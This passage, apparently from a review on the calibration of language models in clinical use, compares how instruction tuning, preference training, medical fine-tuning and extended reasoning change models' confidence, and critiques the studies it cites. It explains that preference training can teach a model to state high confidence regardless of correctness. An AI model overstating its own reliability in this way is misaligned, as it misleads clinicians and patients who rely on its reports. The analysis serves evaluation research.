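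A disclaimer could help a reader if it appeared mainly on bad answers. In Sharma and colleagues' image tests, less accurate models gave more disclaimers (r = −0.64), but a correlation across models doesn't show whether any one model adds disclaimers mainly to its wrong answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* compared answers from the same model across ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that were potentially harmful. With only ten cases, though, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.6 to reach statistical significance.

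## What instruction tuning and medical fine-tuning do to calibration

A model's token probabilities, stated percentages and hedges all depend on its training. Pretraining encourages calibration, but later training on instructions, human preferences or medical tasks can make the model's confidence less reliable even while raising its accuracy.

### How each kind of training changes the probabilities

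Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that 70% of the texts containing a certain description of a patient continue with "appendicitis" and 30% with "gastroenteritis". If the model gives "appendicitis" a probability of q, its average penalty is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. At q = 0.95 it is 0.93, so overconfidence gives the model a higher loss than an accurate probability does.

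Accurate probabilities for single tokens don't guarantee accurate confidence in whole answers, because the same answer can have many wordings. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that confidence in whole answers will also be well calibrated if the model can easily learn, from the question alone, the distribution of its own answers. Pretrained models that answered without writing out their reasoning fitted this prediction, including models with a billion parameters or fewer.

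Supervised fine-tuning, which includes instruction tuning, uses the same penalty on a different kind of data. Each question usually comes with one reference answer, and developers may train on the same examples several times. The penalty on such an example keeps falling until the answer's probability reaches 1, so training continues to raise the probability after the model has learned the answer. In the earlier example with logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0, option A has a probability of 0.83. If fine-tuning raises A's logit to 7, the probability becomes 0.99 and the answer stays the same. If the model gets 83% of such questions right both before and after fine-tuning, it goes from calibrated to overconfident by 16 percentage points.

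Fine-tuning is most likely to make a model overconfident in answers it already knew from pretraining, since further training on them can add confidence but hardly any accuracy. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) investigates this prior knowledge as a cause of poor calibration. Overconfidence isn't inevitable, because supervised fine-tuning on a large, varied set of examples that the model sees only once resembles pretraining and rewards accuracy in the same way.

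Preference training works differently. People (or a model that imitates them) compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The usual objective adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number β sets how heavy that penalty is. If an answer earns reward r, the ideal result of training is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

Suppose the starting model gives "appendicitis" 70% and "gastroenteritis" 30%, the reward for "appendicitis" is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The odds of 7 to 3 are then multiplied by e², which raises them to about 17 to 1, a probability of about 95%. The formula does not make this figure match the share of such patients who have appendicitis.

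Preference training can also change how a model words its confidence. Raters often can't check a diagnosis. If they prefer an assured tone, "I am 95% sure" gets a higher reward than "I am 60% sure" whether or not the diagnosis is right, and the model learns to write the higher number.

Reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers removes the influence of tone but still favours extreme probabilities. If "appendicitis" is right for 70% of the patients who fit a description and "gastroenteritis" for the other 30%, a model that names them in those proportions is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always says "appendicitis" is right 70% of the time, so it earns more reward. Its token probability for "appendicitis" is close to 1 and all its sampled answers agree, although that answer is wrong for 30% of the patients.

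### Before and after post-training

In the best-known measurement of this effect, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration worse. Post-training also improved the model's answers on TruthfulQA, a test that pairs questions with tempting false answers. GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test before training on human feedback, but far better afterward.

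The result is now mainly of historical interest. The company tested only one of its own models, from 2023, on questions that were not specifically medical. It also treated post-training as a single step, so the result can't show which part of post-training worsened calibration.

In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested calibration on medical exam questions. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 official practice material for the US medical licensing examination and asked for a single letter with no written reasoning. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 answered 83.8% of the self-assessment questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 49.1%. GPT-4's probabilities for its answers were also significantly better calibrated than GPT-3.5's.

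This comparison is between two post-trained models, so it doesn't show whether post-training helps or harms calibration. OpenAI had applied the same process to both, so that process alone cannot determine how well calibrated a model is. Accuracy also matters a great deal. If both models had given their answers an average probability of 95%, GPT-4 would have been overconfident by 11 percentage points and GPT-3.5 by 46.

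*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* provides a better-controlled comparison. The researchers compared the pretrained Mistral-7B with a version that had supervised fine-tuning and a version that had supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. They measured confidence by how each version's answers were distributed over different meanings. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the account above, in which the logarithmic penalty encourages accurate probabilities and the preference objective does not. However, the study covers only versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, tested on general questions.

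If the pretrained version of a model is better calibrated, a developer can use it to correct the post-trained version. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) does this by adjusting the post-trained model's confidence towards the pretrained model's on questions where both give the same answer. The restriction makes sense because when the two disagree, the pretrained model's confidence is in a different answer. The method needs no marked answers, so it would suit a hospital with plenty of questions but few clinicians to mark the answers. It does need the pretrained model, however, and Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* that no pretrained version of Phi-3.5 is available.

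### Three ways of training the same model

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same set of mathematics problems. They trained the first by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions, keeping only those with the right final answer. They trained the second by reinforcement learning, with a reward for right answers. The third wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each token, a method called on-policy distillation.

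The researchers measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. For the k most probable tokens,

c = −(1/k) × Σ log p(token)

The score is high when one token takes nearly all the probability, because the other k − 1 tokens then have very small probabilities and so very large negative logarithms. It isn't a probability and has no fixed upper limit, so it isn't directly comparable with a percentage of right answers. The study's results concern discrimination, although it calls its subject calibration.

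The table gives averages over four sets of competition and practice problems. The AUROC measures how well the score, taken before the model wrote anything, predicted whether its most common sampled answer would be right. The last two columns compare a vote among all samples with a vote among the 10% that had the highest average confidence.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all samples | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
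|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

All three methods raised accuracy by more than 11 points, but they affected confidence differently. After reinforcement learning, the AUROC before reasoning was well below 0.5, so the model tended to start out more confident on problems it went on to get wrong. The score still carried information. On MATH500, the largest of the four sets, reversing it would raise the AUROC from 0.255 to 0.745, slightly above the distilled model's 0.734. A developer who kept the starting model's threshold would have tended to defer questions the new model got right.

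The reinforcement-learning version's confidence became useful once it had written its solutions, and voting among its most confident samples raised accuracy by 5.4 points. The same rule lowered accuracy by about five points for each of the other two versions. Some of that loss may come from voting with a tenth as many samples, which can lower accuracy even if the confidence score is uninformative rather than misleading.

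Li, Du and colleagues found, though, that the distilled model began with higher confidence in its right solutions than in its wrong ones, but had higher confidence in the wrong ones by the later part. The supervised version kept a fairly steady confidence gap between right and wrong solutions, which made its confidence useful for abandoning bad attempts early. On one competition set, stopping enough low-confidence solutions to cut token use to 30% of the usual amount raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%.

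The researchers then scored confidence only over the part of each solution where it had been informative. For the reinforcement-learning version, this brought average accuracy to 63.5%, 6.1 points above an ordinary vote. They chose those parts by studying one of the four test sets, so the gain on that set is probably overstated. Using the rule for early stopping also requires knowing how far through the solution the model is, which a developer can't know exactly until the solution ends.

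Every version started from the same model and used the same problems, so the differences between them are easier to attribute to the training method than in most studies. But the starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show what was lost after pretraining. It also covers only mathematics, where the model writes long solutions that a clinical question may not require.

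Other experiments confirm that the effect of supervised fine-tuning varies. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), it restored good calibration to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose last stage of training had been reinforcement learning. The training examples covered the same seven tasks as the tests and included some in which the model judged its own answers, so ordinary instruction tuning might not help as much. Accuracy also depended on the source of the training answers. Fine-tuning on the original solutions to a set of school mathematics problems lowered it from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas fine-tuning on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

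Further reinforcement learning in that study also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it did so because accuracy rose while confidence stayed extreme. A model that is always close to 100% confident will look better calibrated on any test where it answers more questions correctly.

Whether fine-tuning appears to help can depend on the choice of confidence score. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured the prediction rejection ratio for seven scores. The ratio is 1 if withholding the least confident answers removes errors as efficiently as possible and 0 if it does no better than withholding at random. For average token probability, supervised fine-tuning raised the ratio from 0.09 to 0.37 on a translation task and from 0.06 to 0.35 on reading questions, but left it near 0 on school mathematics. For another score, the ratio on the same reading questions fell from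 0.09 to −0.24, which is worse than random. A threshold that worked before fine-tuning therefore needs testing again afterwards.

### A medical Llama and its general counterpart

Developers often fine-tune general models on medical text to improve their clinical answers, but greater accuracy does not always bring better calibration. In Testoni and Calixto's study, the biomedical model that was most accurate on procedure questions was also the worst calibrated on them. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical on two tests built from health records and found that the medical model was less accurate and worse calibrated.

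In the first test, models had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. The general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, got 76.1% of 1,495 questions right and the medical model, UltraMedical, got 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second test, models saw a term in context and had to say whether it was jargon. There were 2,990 questions, and the correct answer was yes for half of them and no for the other half. Llama scored 58.8% and UltraMedical scored 53.1%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

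Both tests derived confidence from the logits of the option letters. On both, UltraMedical's accuracy fell further below its confidence among its most confident answers, a pattern of overconfidence.

For the jargon test, Keng and Sun also examined the questions that only one of the two models got wrong. The table's last row shows the average gap between the two options' logits as a probability, calculated as 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)).

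| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only this model got wrong | 197 | 368 |
| Ordinary terms it called jargon | 1 | 367 |
| Jargon it called ordinary | 196 | 1 |
| Average logit gap on these errors | 1.64 | 3.04 |
| Probability corresponding to that gap | 84% | 95% |

UltraMedical was more confident in its errors, but the two columns cover different questions and opposite kinds of mistake, so the gaps don't measure how the models' confidence would differ on the same error. The gaps also exclude correct answers, so they can't measure calibration on their own.

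The answer key has a more serious problem. Keng and Sun took their terms from a collection in which experts had marked words that people with no more than a seventh-grade education would find hard. Software then reclassified a term as ordinary if its medical definition resembled a non-medical one in a dictionary. But the prompt defined jargon as terms a layperson is unlikely to understand. Some of the "ordinary" terms may well fit that description, in which case some of UltraMedical's 367 false alarms were right answers. The definition test doesn't have this problem, so the overconfidence on that test is better evidence, even though the difference in accuracy was small.

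The researchers also found that largely the same parts of the two models contributed most to the answers, but UltraMedical gave more weight to a few parts that favoured the answer "jargon". Reducing the influence of those parts raised its accuracy on the jargon test from 53.1% to 56.1%. Temperature scaling could not have produced this gain, since it doesn't change a model's answers.

Tanwar and colleagues also found that medical fine-tuning altered only a small part of the internal representations of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5. They didn't report calibration in that analysis, and a small internal change doesn't guarantee a small change in confidence.

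The two Llama models have the same architecture and size, but Keng and Sun caution that UltraMedical's training data and procedure prevent them from isolating the effect of medical fine-tuning. They tried to train their own medical version under controlled conditions, but the results were too unreliable to use. The study therefore shows that this medical model was more overconfident than its general counterpart, but doesn't show that medical text was the reason.

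### Gemma and MedGemma on the risk of death

The result was more even for a larger pair of models. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2026) compared the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with MedGemma, which has the same architecture and further training on medical data. Each model read the test results of 500 coronary care patients from the first 48 hours after an emergency admission and stated the probability that each patient would die in the unit. These probabilities are forecasts about patients, not confidence in an answer, so the ECE here compares stated risks with the share of patients who died.

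Clinicians often omit a test when they aren't worried, so the researchers examined how the models interpreted missing tests. They varied the prompt, asking each model five times per patient.

| Prompt | Gemma 3, ECE | MedGemma, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Left out missing tests | 0.332 | 0.338 |
| Listed them as "Not measured" | 0.317 | 0.340 |
| Asked the model to consider why tests were missing | 0.417 | 0.409 |
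| Told the model that a missing test suggests a stable patient | 0.237 | 0.310 |

The two models' 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely with the first and third prompts, and by more than half their width with the second. Medical training had no visible effect on calibration with these prompts. Both models assessed the same patients, so an analysis of the paired differences might detect an effect that the separate intervals don't show.

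Only the last prompt produced a clear difference between Gemma and MedGemma. Compared with listing the missing tests, it reduced Gemma's ECE by 0.080 and MedGemma's by 0.030. MedGemma may have responded less to the instruction, rather than being worse at assessing the patients' risk. A study of ordinary use, where nobody tells the model how to interpret a missing test, would probably have found the two about equally well calibrated.

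Kobayashi and colleagues write that the standard Gemma model consistently gives calibrated probabilities, but an ECE of 0.237 to 0.417 is poor. With missing tests left out, the average logarithmic penalty was 0.640 for Gemma and 0.643 for MedGemma, only slightly better than the 0.693 that a program would score by giving every patient a 50% risk of death.

### The LLaVA-Med comparison

The largest reported difference between a medical and a general model comes from questions about medical images. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,179 closed-ended questions from three collections and had them state their confidence. These are the averages for a plain request.

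| Model | Type | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-med-7B | Medical | 44.28% | 0.495 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | General | 32.70% | 0.564 |
| Molmo-7B | General | 27.68% | 0.519 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 25.62% | 0.496 |

Du and colleagues compare LLaVA-Med with Molmo and suggest that supervised fine-tuning on medical data may impair calibration. But the two models came from different developers and had different general training, so Molmo's results don't show how LLaVA-Med would have behaved without its medical data.

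The difference in accuracy alone could produce the whole gap in ECE. Suppose both models stated 90% confidence for every answer, and one was right 46% of the time and the other 62%. Their ECEs would be 44% and 28%. To attribute the gap to medical fine-tuning, we would need the ECE and accuracy of the same model before and after fine-tuning.

LLaVA-NeXT is a somewhat closer comparison, because its full name and LLaVA-Med's both include Mistral-7B, a language model. The difference in ECE shrinks from about 17 points to 12 with this comparison. However, LLaVA-NeXT is an upgraded general model with better visual reasoning, so the two still differ in more than medical training.

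MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained by reinforcement learning, had the lowest ECE of the four, which is also evidence against the idea that medical models are the overconfident ones. Supervised fine-tuning in particular may do harm, but one model of each kind is too few to tell. The AUROCs are all close to 0.5, so none of the four could reliably identify its own errors when simply asked for its confidence.

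### Damage to token probabilities and to stated confidence

Fine-tuning can change a model's token probabilities and its stated confidence separately. Training on option letters can push the probability of the chosen letter towards 1 while the model still writes "80%" when asked for its confidence. Training on conversations can teach it to write "95%" without much effect on the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Temperature scaling can correct token probabilities that are uniformly too extreme, but rescaling does little for a model that states 90% for nearly every answer, because its stated confidence barely varies.

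Most comparisons of models before and after tuning measure token probabilities or sampled answers. This is partly because a pretrained model has learned to continue text rather than follow requests, so it may not state a meaningful confidence to compare with the tuned model's. The table shows what each comparison measured and how far it kept the underlying model the same.

| Comparison | Signal | Held fixed | Other differences |
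|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 before and after post-training | Token probability | Pretrained model | Several kinds of training at once |
| Mistral-7B, supervised and DPO versions | Sampled answers | Pretrained model | New data at each stage |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, three trained versions | Concentration of token probabilities | Starting model and problems | Source of solutions or feedback |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and UltraMedical | Token probability | Architecture and size | Training data and procedure |
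| Gemma 3 and MedGemma | Stated risk | Architecture and size | Further medical training as a whole |
| LLaVA-Med and Molmo | Stated confidence | Approximate size | Starting model, general data, medical data |

The evidence that post-training can damage calibration is strongest for general models and for signals computed from their probabilities or samples. Among medically fine-tuned models, UltraMedical's token probabilities were overconfident, and MedGemma's stated risks were about as poor as Gemma's. These results come from different models, signals and tasks, so they don't show that medical training harms the calibration of token probabilities but not of stated confidence.

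Existing models allow a more direct test. Tanwar and colleagues used two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, that each have a general instruction-tuned version and a medical version (Aloe-Alpha and Aloe-Beta, respectively). Researchers could give all three versions in each family the same medical questions, take token probabilities from each, and also ask the two tuned versions to state their confidence. Reporting accuracy with ECE and AUROC would show whether a medical version had become more confident or less accurate, or whether its confidence had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

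## How extended reasoning changes confidence

Reasoning models write intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning based on whether their answers are right. For a clinical case, the model might list possible diagnoses in the trace, compare each with the findings, and return to one it had ruled out. Ordinary models also write a trace, usually a shorter one, if prompted to think step by step. Some developers let users set a thinking budget, which limits the number of tokens in the trace.

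Longer reasoning often makes answers more accurate. Its effect on confidence depends on whether the developer measures confidence by reading token probabilities, comparing repeated answers or asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

### Why the answer token becomes predictable

A model without a trace computes the probability of option B from the question alone. A reasoning model computes it from the question and everything it has just written. If the trace r ends with "so this must be a pulmonary embolism", the letter for pulmonary embolism is almost certain to follow. The model's overall probability for an answer is an average over all the traces it could have written:

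P(answer | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

Suppose that 60% of a model's reasoning traces for a breathless patient conclude with pulmonary embolism, 30% with pneumonia and 10% with pericarditis, and that after each trace the model gives the matching answer letter a probability of 0.99. A developer who reads that probability will see 0.99 whichever diagnosis the trace reached. The model's uncertainty comes from the random sampling of the trace, so a single answer doesn't reveal it. Ten separately sampled traces would give a rough estimate, because about six would name pulmonary embolism. The developer has to sample the whole trace each time, because resampling only the final letter would nearly always give the same one.

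Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this effect implicit answer conditioning in *The Cost of Reasoning*. They tested four open vision-language models, which take both images and text, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The questions covered pet breeds, general knowledge applied to photographs, visual mathematics and expert-level problems from many subjects, so the results come from outside clinical practice.

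Reasoning worsened the calibration of token probability in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. It improved the calibration of agreement among ten answers in all 16 combinations. For InternVL3-9B on the mathematics questions, the expected calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200 for token probability and fell from 0.179 to 0.125 for agreement.

Part of the improvement in agreement may come from the sampling settings. For two of the four models, the researchers used nucleus sampling with a top-p of 0.8, which can hide uncertainty about a one-token answer by excluding less likely tokens. When a model reasons first, its samples can diverge at any of the dozens or hundreds of tokens before the answer.

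The researchers also measured how well each signal ranks answers, using the prediction rejection ratio (1 is best, 0 is chance). The table compares Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning, the same model told to think step by step, and a version trained to reason.

| Questions | Token probability: none | Prompted | Trained | Agreement: none | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
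| General knowledge | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| Expert-level problems | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| Mathematics | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

On the mathematics questions, the reasoning-trained model got 80% right, compared with 64% for the model without reasoning, but its token probability separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance. Agreement between reasoning traces became a much more useful signal. On pet breeds, however, both signals got worse, and reasoning slightly lowered accuracy. Recognising a breed depends mostly on visual perception, and writing about the picture adds little. Some medical image questions, such as naming a skin lesion, may be similar. Agreement between traces would then be less reliable for those questions than the mathematics results suggest.

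To test their explanation, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 general-knowledge questions on which the model's trace mentioned its eventual answer. They replaced each mention with a placeholder and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 measured without reasoning. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens raised it only to 0.210. The answer's presence in the trace therefore accounts for most of the drop in the ratio on these questions. The test is harder to interpret on the mathematics questions, where hiding random tokens made the ranking much worse, perhaps because it removed steps of the calculation.

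Confidence was lower after longer traces, so length did not cause the high confidence. Confidence was higher when a trace mentioned the answer more often, even among wrong answers. As a trace progressed, the answer's probability rose at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers. Temperature scaling might lower the average probability to a sensible level, but it would do little to restore the lost ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

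### Stated confidence and the length of reasoning

A stated percentage doesn't have to saturate in this way, because a model can write any number after its reasoning. Studies of whether more reasoning improves that number disagree. Part of the disagreement comes from how much the extra reasoning improves the answers:

change in overconfidence = change in average confidence − change in accuracy

Suppose longer reasoning raises a model's average confidence from 85% to 92%. If accuracy rises from 60% to 72%, the model's overconfidence falls from 25 percentage points to 20. If accuracy rises only from 40% to 41%, overconfidence grows from 45 percentage points to 51.

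In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more reasoning improved calibration on one set of questions and worsened it on another. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all released between December 2024 and February 2025, on general questions. The models often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. The researchers then varied the reasoning effort for Claude and o3-mini. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, accuracy rose slightly and the ECE rose by much more.

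The difference between the two tests makes sense because a model can work out the answer to a science problem, but thinking for longer is unlikely to supply an obscure fact it never learned. Longer reasoning can still add arguments for a wrong guess.

Averaged over all the question sets, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, although the paper's abstract states that models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". The best support for this claim comes from questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, where the ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Accuracy in this group is zero by definition, so the ECE equals the average stated confidence. The group also leaves out every error that extra reasoning corrected. These figures show that the models became more confident in persistent errors, but not that those errors became harder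 to distinguish from right answers, because confidence in right answers may also have risen.

Welch and colleagues also found that the effect of reasoning depended on the task. They asked four models whether their own answers were correct and used the probability of "yes" as the confidence score. With reasoning, the score's ECE fell for all four models on the mathematics and expert-level questions but rose for all four on general knowledge, where all four also became less accurate.

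#### Evidence from small models

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose that more reasoning improves calibration at first but later worsens it, because the model commits to an early guess and then justifies it. Their data don't support this pattern. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions, mostly about arithmetic and logic, and used four prompts to request different amounts of reasoning. The table's confidence column is the sum of the reported accuracy and overconfidence.

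| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 95% | 49 points | 0.044 |
| Light | 73% | 98% | 25 points | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65% | 99% | 34 points | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 74% | 98% | 25 points | 0.015 |

An ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, because sorting answers into bins can increase the measured error but not reduce it below that gap. With an overconfidence of 49 points, the ECE must be at least 0.49, so the reported 0.044 is impossible if both figures describe the same answers. Every row has the same problem. The accuracy and overconfidence columns suggest that heavy reasoning halved the overconfidence, mainly because the model got more questions right while its confidence stayed near 100%.

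Even this conclusion is tentative, because only 42% of all responses contained a usable answer and confidence, and the usable share may have differed between prompts. The researchers tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only without reasoning, so the study does not show how reasoning affects that model.

#### Confidence in an answer and confidence in the evidence

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge experts' confidence rather than its own. They showed it statements from international climate reports and asked it to guess whether the scientists had labelled their confidence low, medium, high or very high. In the health task, it had to guess how the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified chemicals and other exposures, from carcinogenic to probably not carcinogenic.

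In this study, overconfidence means that the model guessed a higher label than the experts had given. The model did not rate its own answers, and it could count as overconfident even if it would have rated its guesses as unreliable. The result is more relevant to a chatbot that tells a patient how strong the evidence is that a substance causes cancer than to one that rates its own diagnosis.

On the climate statements, overconfidence rose from 6% without thinking to 21.3% with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. On the cancer classifications, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320. Budgets went up to 24,576 tokens, so these increases occurred within the first 2% of the range. They show that a little thinking increased overconfidence, which is different from the paper's broader claim that overconfidence keeps rising as budgets grow.

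Accuracy on the climate statements also fluctuated with the thinking budget. It was 41.7% without thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, and was 35.7% with 768 tokens and 41.7% again at the maximum budget. The test had 300 statements, so the gain at the best budget was ten statements, and the researchers identified that budget from the same results. On the cancer classifications, accuracy fell from 66.9% without thinking to 62.2% at the maximum budget.

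Lacombe and colleagues found a much larger gain from letting the model search the web, which raised accuracy on the climate statements from 45.0% to 88.3%. They conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. However, the confidence label appears directly after each statement in the published climate reports, so the model could have found the answer by searching, without judging any evidence.

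#### Reasoning about the answer and about the confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable models without reasoning training in every setup tested. A reasoning model could have this advantage at its usual reasoning length and still lose some of it when it thinks for longer on questions it can't answer.

The models in this study had to reason about their confidence as well as the answer. Three of them (R1-Distill, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1) rarely did so in their traces, so the researchers forced them to. The reasoning models remained better calibrated even when the researchers gave the non-reasoning models a two-step prompt and other, more elaborate prompts. The result therefore applies to traces in which the model considers how doubtful its answer is. A trace in which the model only argues for a diagnosis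 may have a different effect.

An experiment by Mei and colleagues also suggests that the content of the reasoning matters. They gave a model's reasoning trace to a fresh copy of the same model and asked for a new confidence in the original answer. When the request was neutral, average calibration got slightly worse. When they told the second copy to look for flaws in the trace, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, so developers would have to test this method on the specific model they use.

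Clinical questions probably vary in the same way. Diagnosing a patient from a full case history resembles solving a GPQA problem, because working through the findings can change the answer. Giving the dose of a rarely used drug is more like answering a SimpleQA question. If this comparison holds, longer reasoning should improve the calibration of stated confidence more for diagnostic questions than for questions about rare facts.

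The medical results reported earlier aren't direct tests of this. Step-by-step prompts did little for small models on medical images, but that test didn't compare these two kinds of question. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in much more than reasoning, and GPT-6 Sol's results come only from its default reasoning setting.

### Agreement between traces on clinical questions

Testoni and Calixto provide a closer comparison for agreement because they tested both Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning traces from its larger R1 model. On the six more common specialties, the reasoning version got about 85% of the examination questions right and the Llama model about 77%, with each specialty weighted equally.

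At a sampling temperature of 1, semantic entropy ranked the reasoning model's answers better than Llama's (AUROC 0.898 against 0.858). The reasoning model had a higher ECE (0.119 against 0.036) and was no more accurate than Llama, but the temperature may explain both results as much as the reasoning does.

Agreement among traces ranked answers well even after reasoning, which is consistent with the results of Welch and colleagues. However, agreement still misses errors that every trace repeats.

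### Reading doubt from the trace

Sampling ten long traces is slow and expensive, so Testoni and Calixto also tried to estimate confidence from a single one. They had noticed that DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B often questioned their own reasoning in writing. The researchers counted three features of each response:

- the number of tokens in the trace
- the number of questions the model posed to itself
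- the number of times the word "Wait" appeared

They then predicted whether the answer was right using ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum while keeping the weights small. They fitted it on 40% of the data, using the answer key, and tested it on the rest. Logistic regression and an unweighted sum of the three counts also worked fairly well, while random forests, a small neural network and text embeddings did worse. The table shows the fitted weights.

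| | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.827 | 0.856 |
| Tokens in the trace | −0.093 | −0.153 |
| Questions to itself | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Occurrences of "Wait" | −0.084 | +0.071 |

The starting values are close to the models' accuracy, which suggests that the researchers standardised the counts, so that 0 means an average count and 1 means one standard deviation above average. If so, the estimated chance of a right answer is 0.65 for DeepSeek and 0.77 for s1.1 when a trace is one standard deviation above average in both length and use of "Wait".

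Longer reasoning traces were associated with more errors in both models, but the weights for "Wait" had opposite signs. Long traces probably contain more words like "Wait", so its weight describes the effect of an extra "Wait" in a trace of the same length. The word may indicate confusion in one model and useful checking in the other. A hospital couldn't use one model's weights for another, and might have to refit them after a model update.

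For DeepSeek, the trace score had an AUROC of 0.793, far above both token-probability methods in the earlier table and only 0.044 below semantic entropy. For s1.1, its AUROC was 0.769, slightly below summed token log-probabilities and well below semantic entropy. On the less common specialties, the score again worked for DeepSeek but brought little improvement for s1.1.

The trace score had a lower ECE than semantic entropy for both models, at 0.014 for DeepSeek and 0.039 for s1.1. But this comparison favors the trace score, because the researchers fitted its regression to graded answers and left the other scores uncorrected. Semantic entropy still had better Brier scores, at 0.088 for both models, compared with the trace score's 0.095 for DeepSeek and 0.116 for s1.1.

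One of the paper's examples shows the kind of doubt the score can detect. A tall 28-year-old man with hypermobile joints has sudden, ripping chest pain that spreads to his back, and the question is which heart murmur he is likely to have. DeepSeek's trace identifies a probable tear in the aorta, then states that the murmur this would typically cause is not among the options. After several uses of "Wait", it selects the murmur of an abnormal aortic valve. The murmur of mitral valve prolapse, which is common in people with this build, was also an option and arguably a better one.

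In the same example, the model wrote the letter C before its trace, as the prompt had instructed, and again after it. If this happened often, the traces partly measure how hard it was to justify an answer the model had already given. The same features might behave differently in a model that reasons before answering.

### Reasoning and the willingness to abstain

Doubt that a model expresses in its reasoning trace helps a patient only if it affects the reply. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions a model should not answer outright, for example because the answer is unknown, the premise is false or necessary information is missing. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, which such training usually focuses on. A carefully written system prompt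 increased abstention but did not solve the problem.

Reinforcement learning could produce this result if it rewards only a correct final answer, because a guess sometimes earns a reward and "I don't know" never does. One of the datasets, MediQ, contains medical questions with parts of the patient's history missing, but most of the others are not medical. A hospital therefore can't infer from the 24% average how much less often a reasoning model would abstain on its patients' questions.

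## Deciding when a model should answer and when it should defer

Whether a model should answer a medical question depends on its confidence, on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and on who would deal with the question if the model did not. A model that is 85% sure could therefore reasonably answer one question and withhold its answer to another.

### The threshold and the cost of an error

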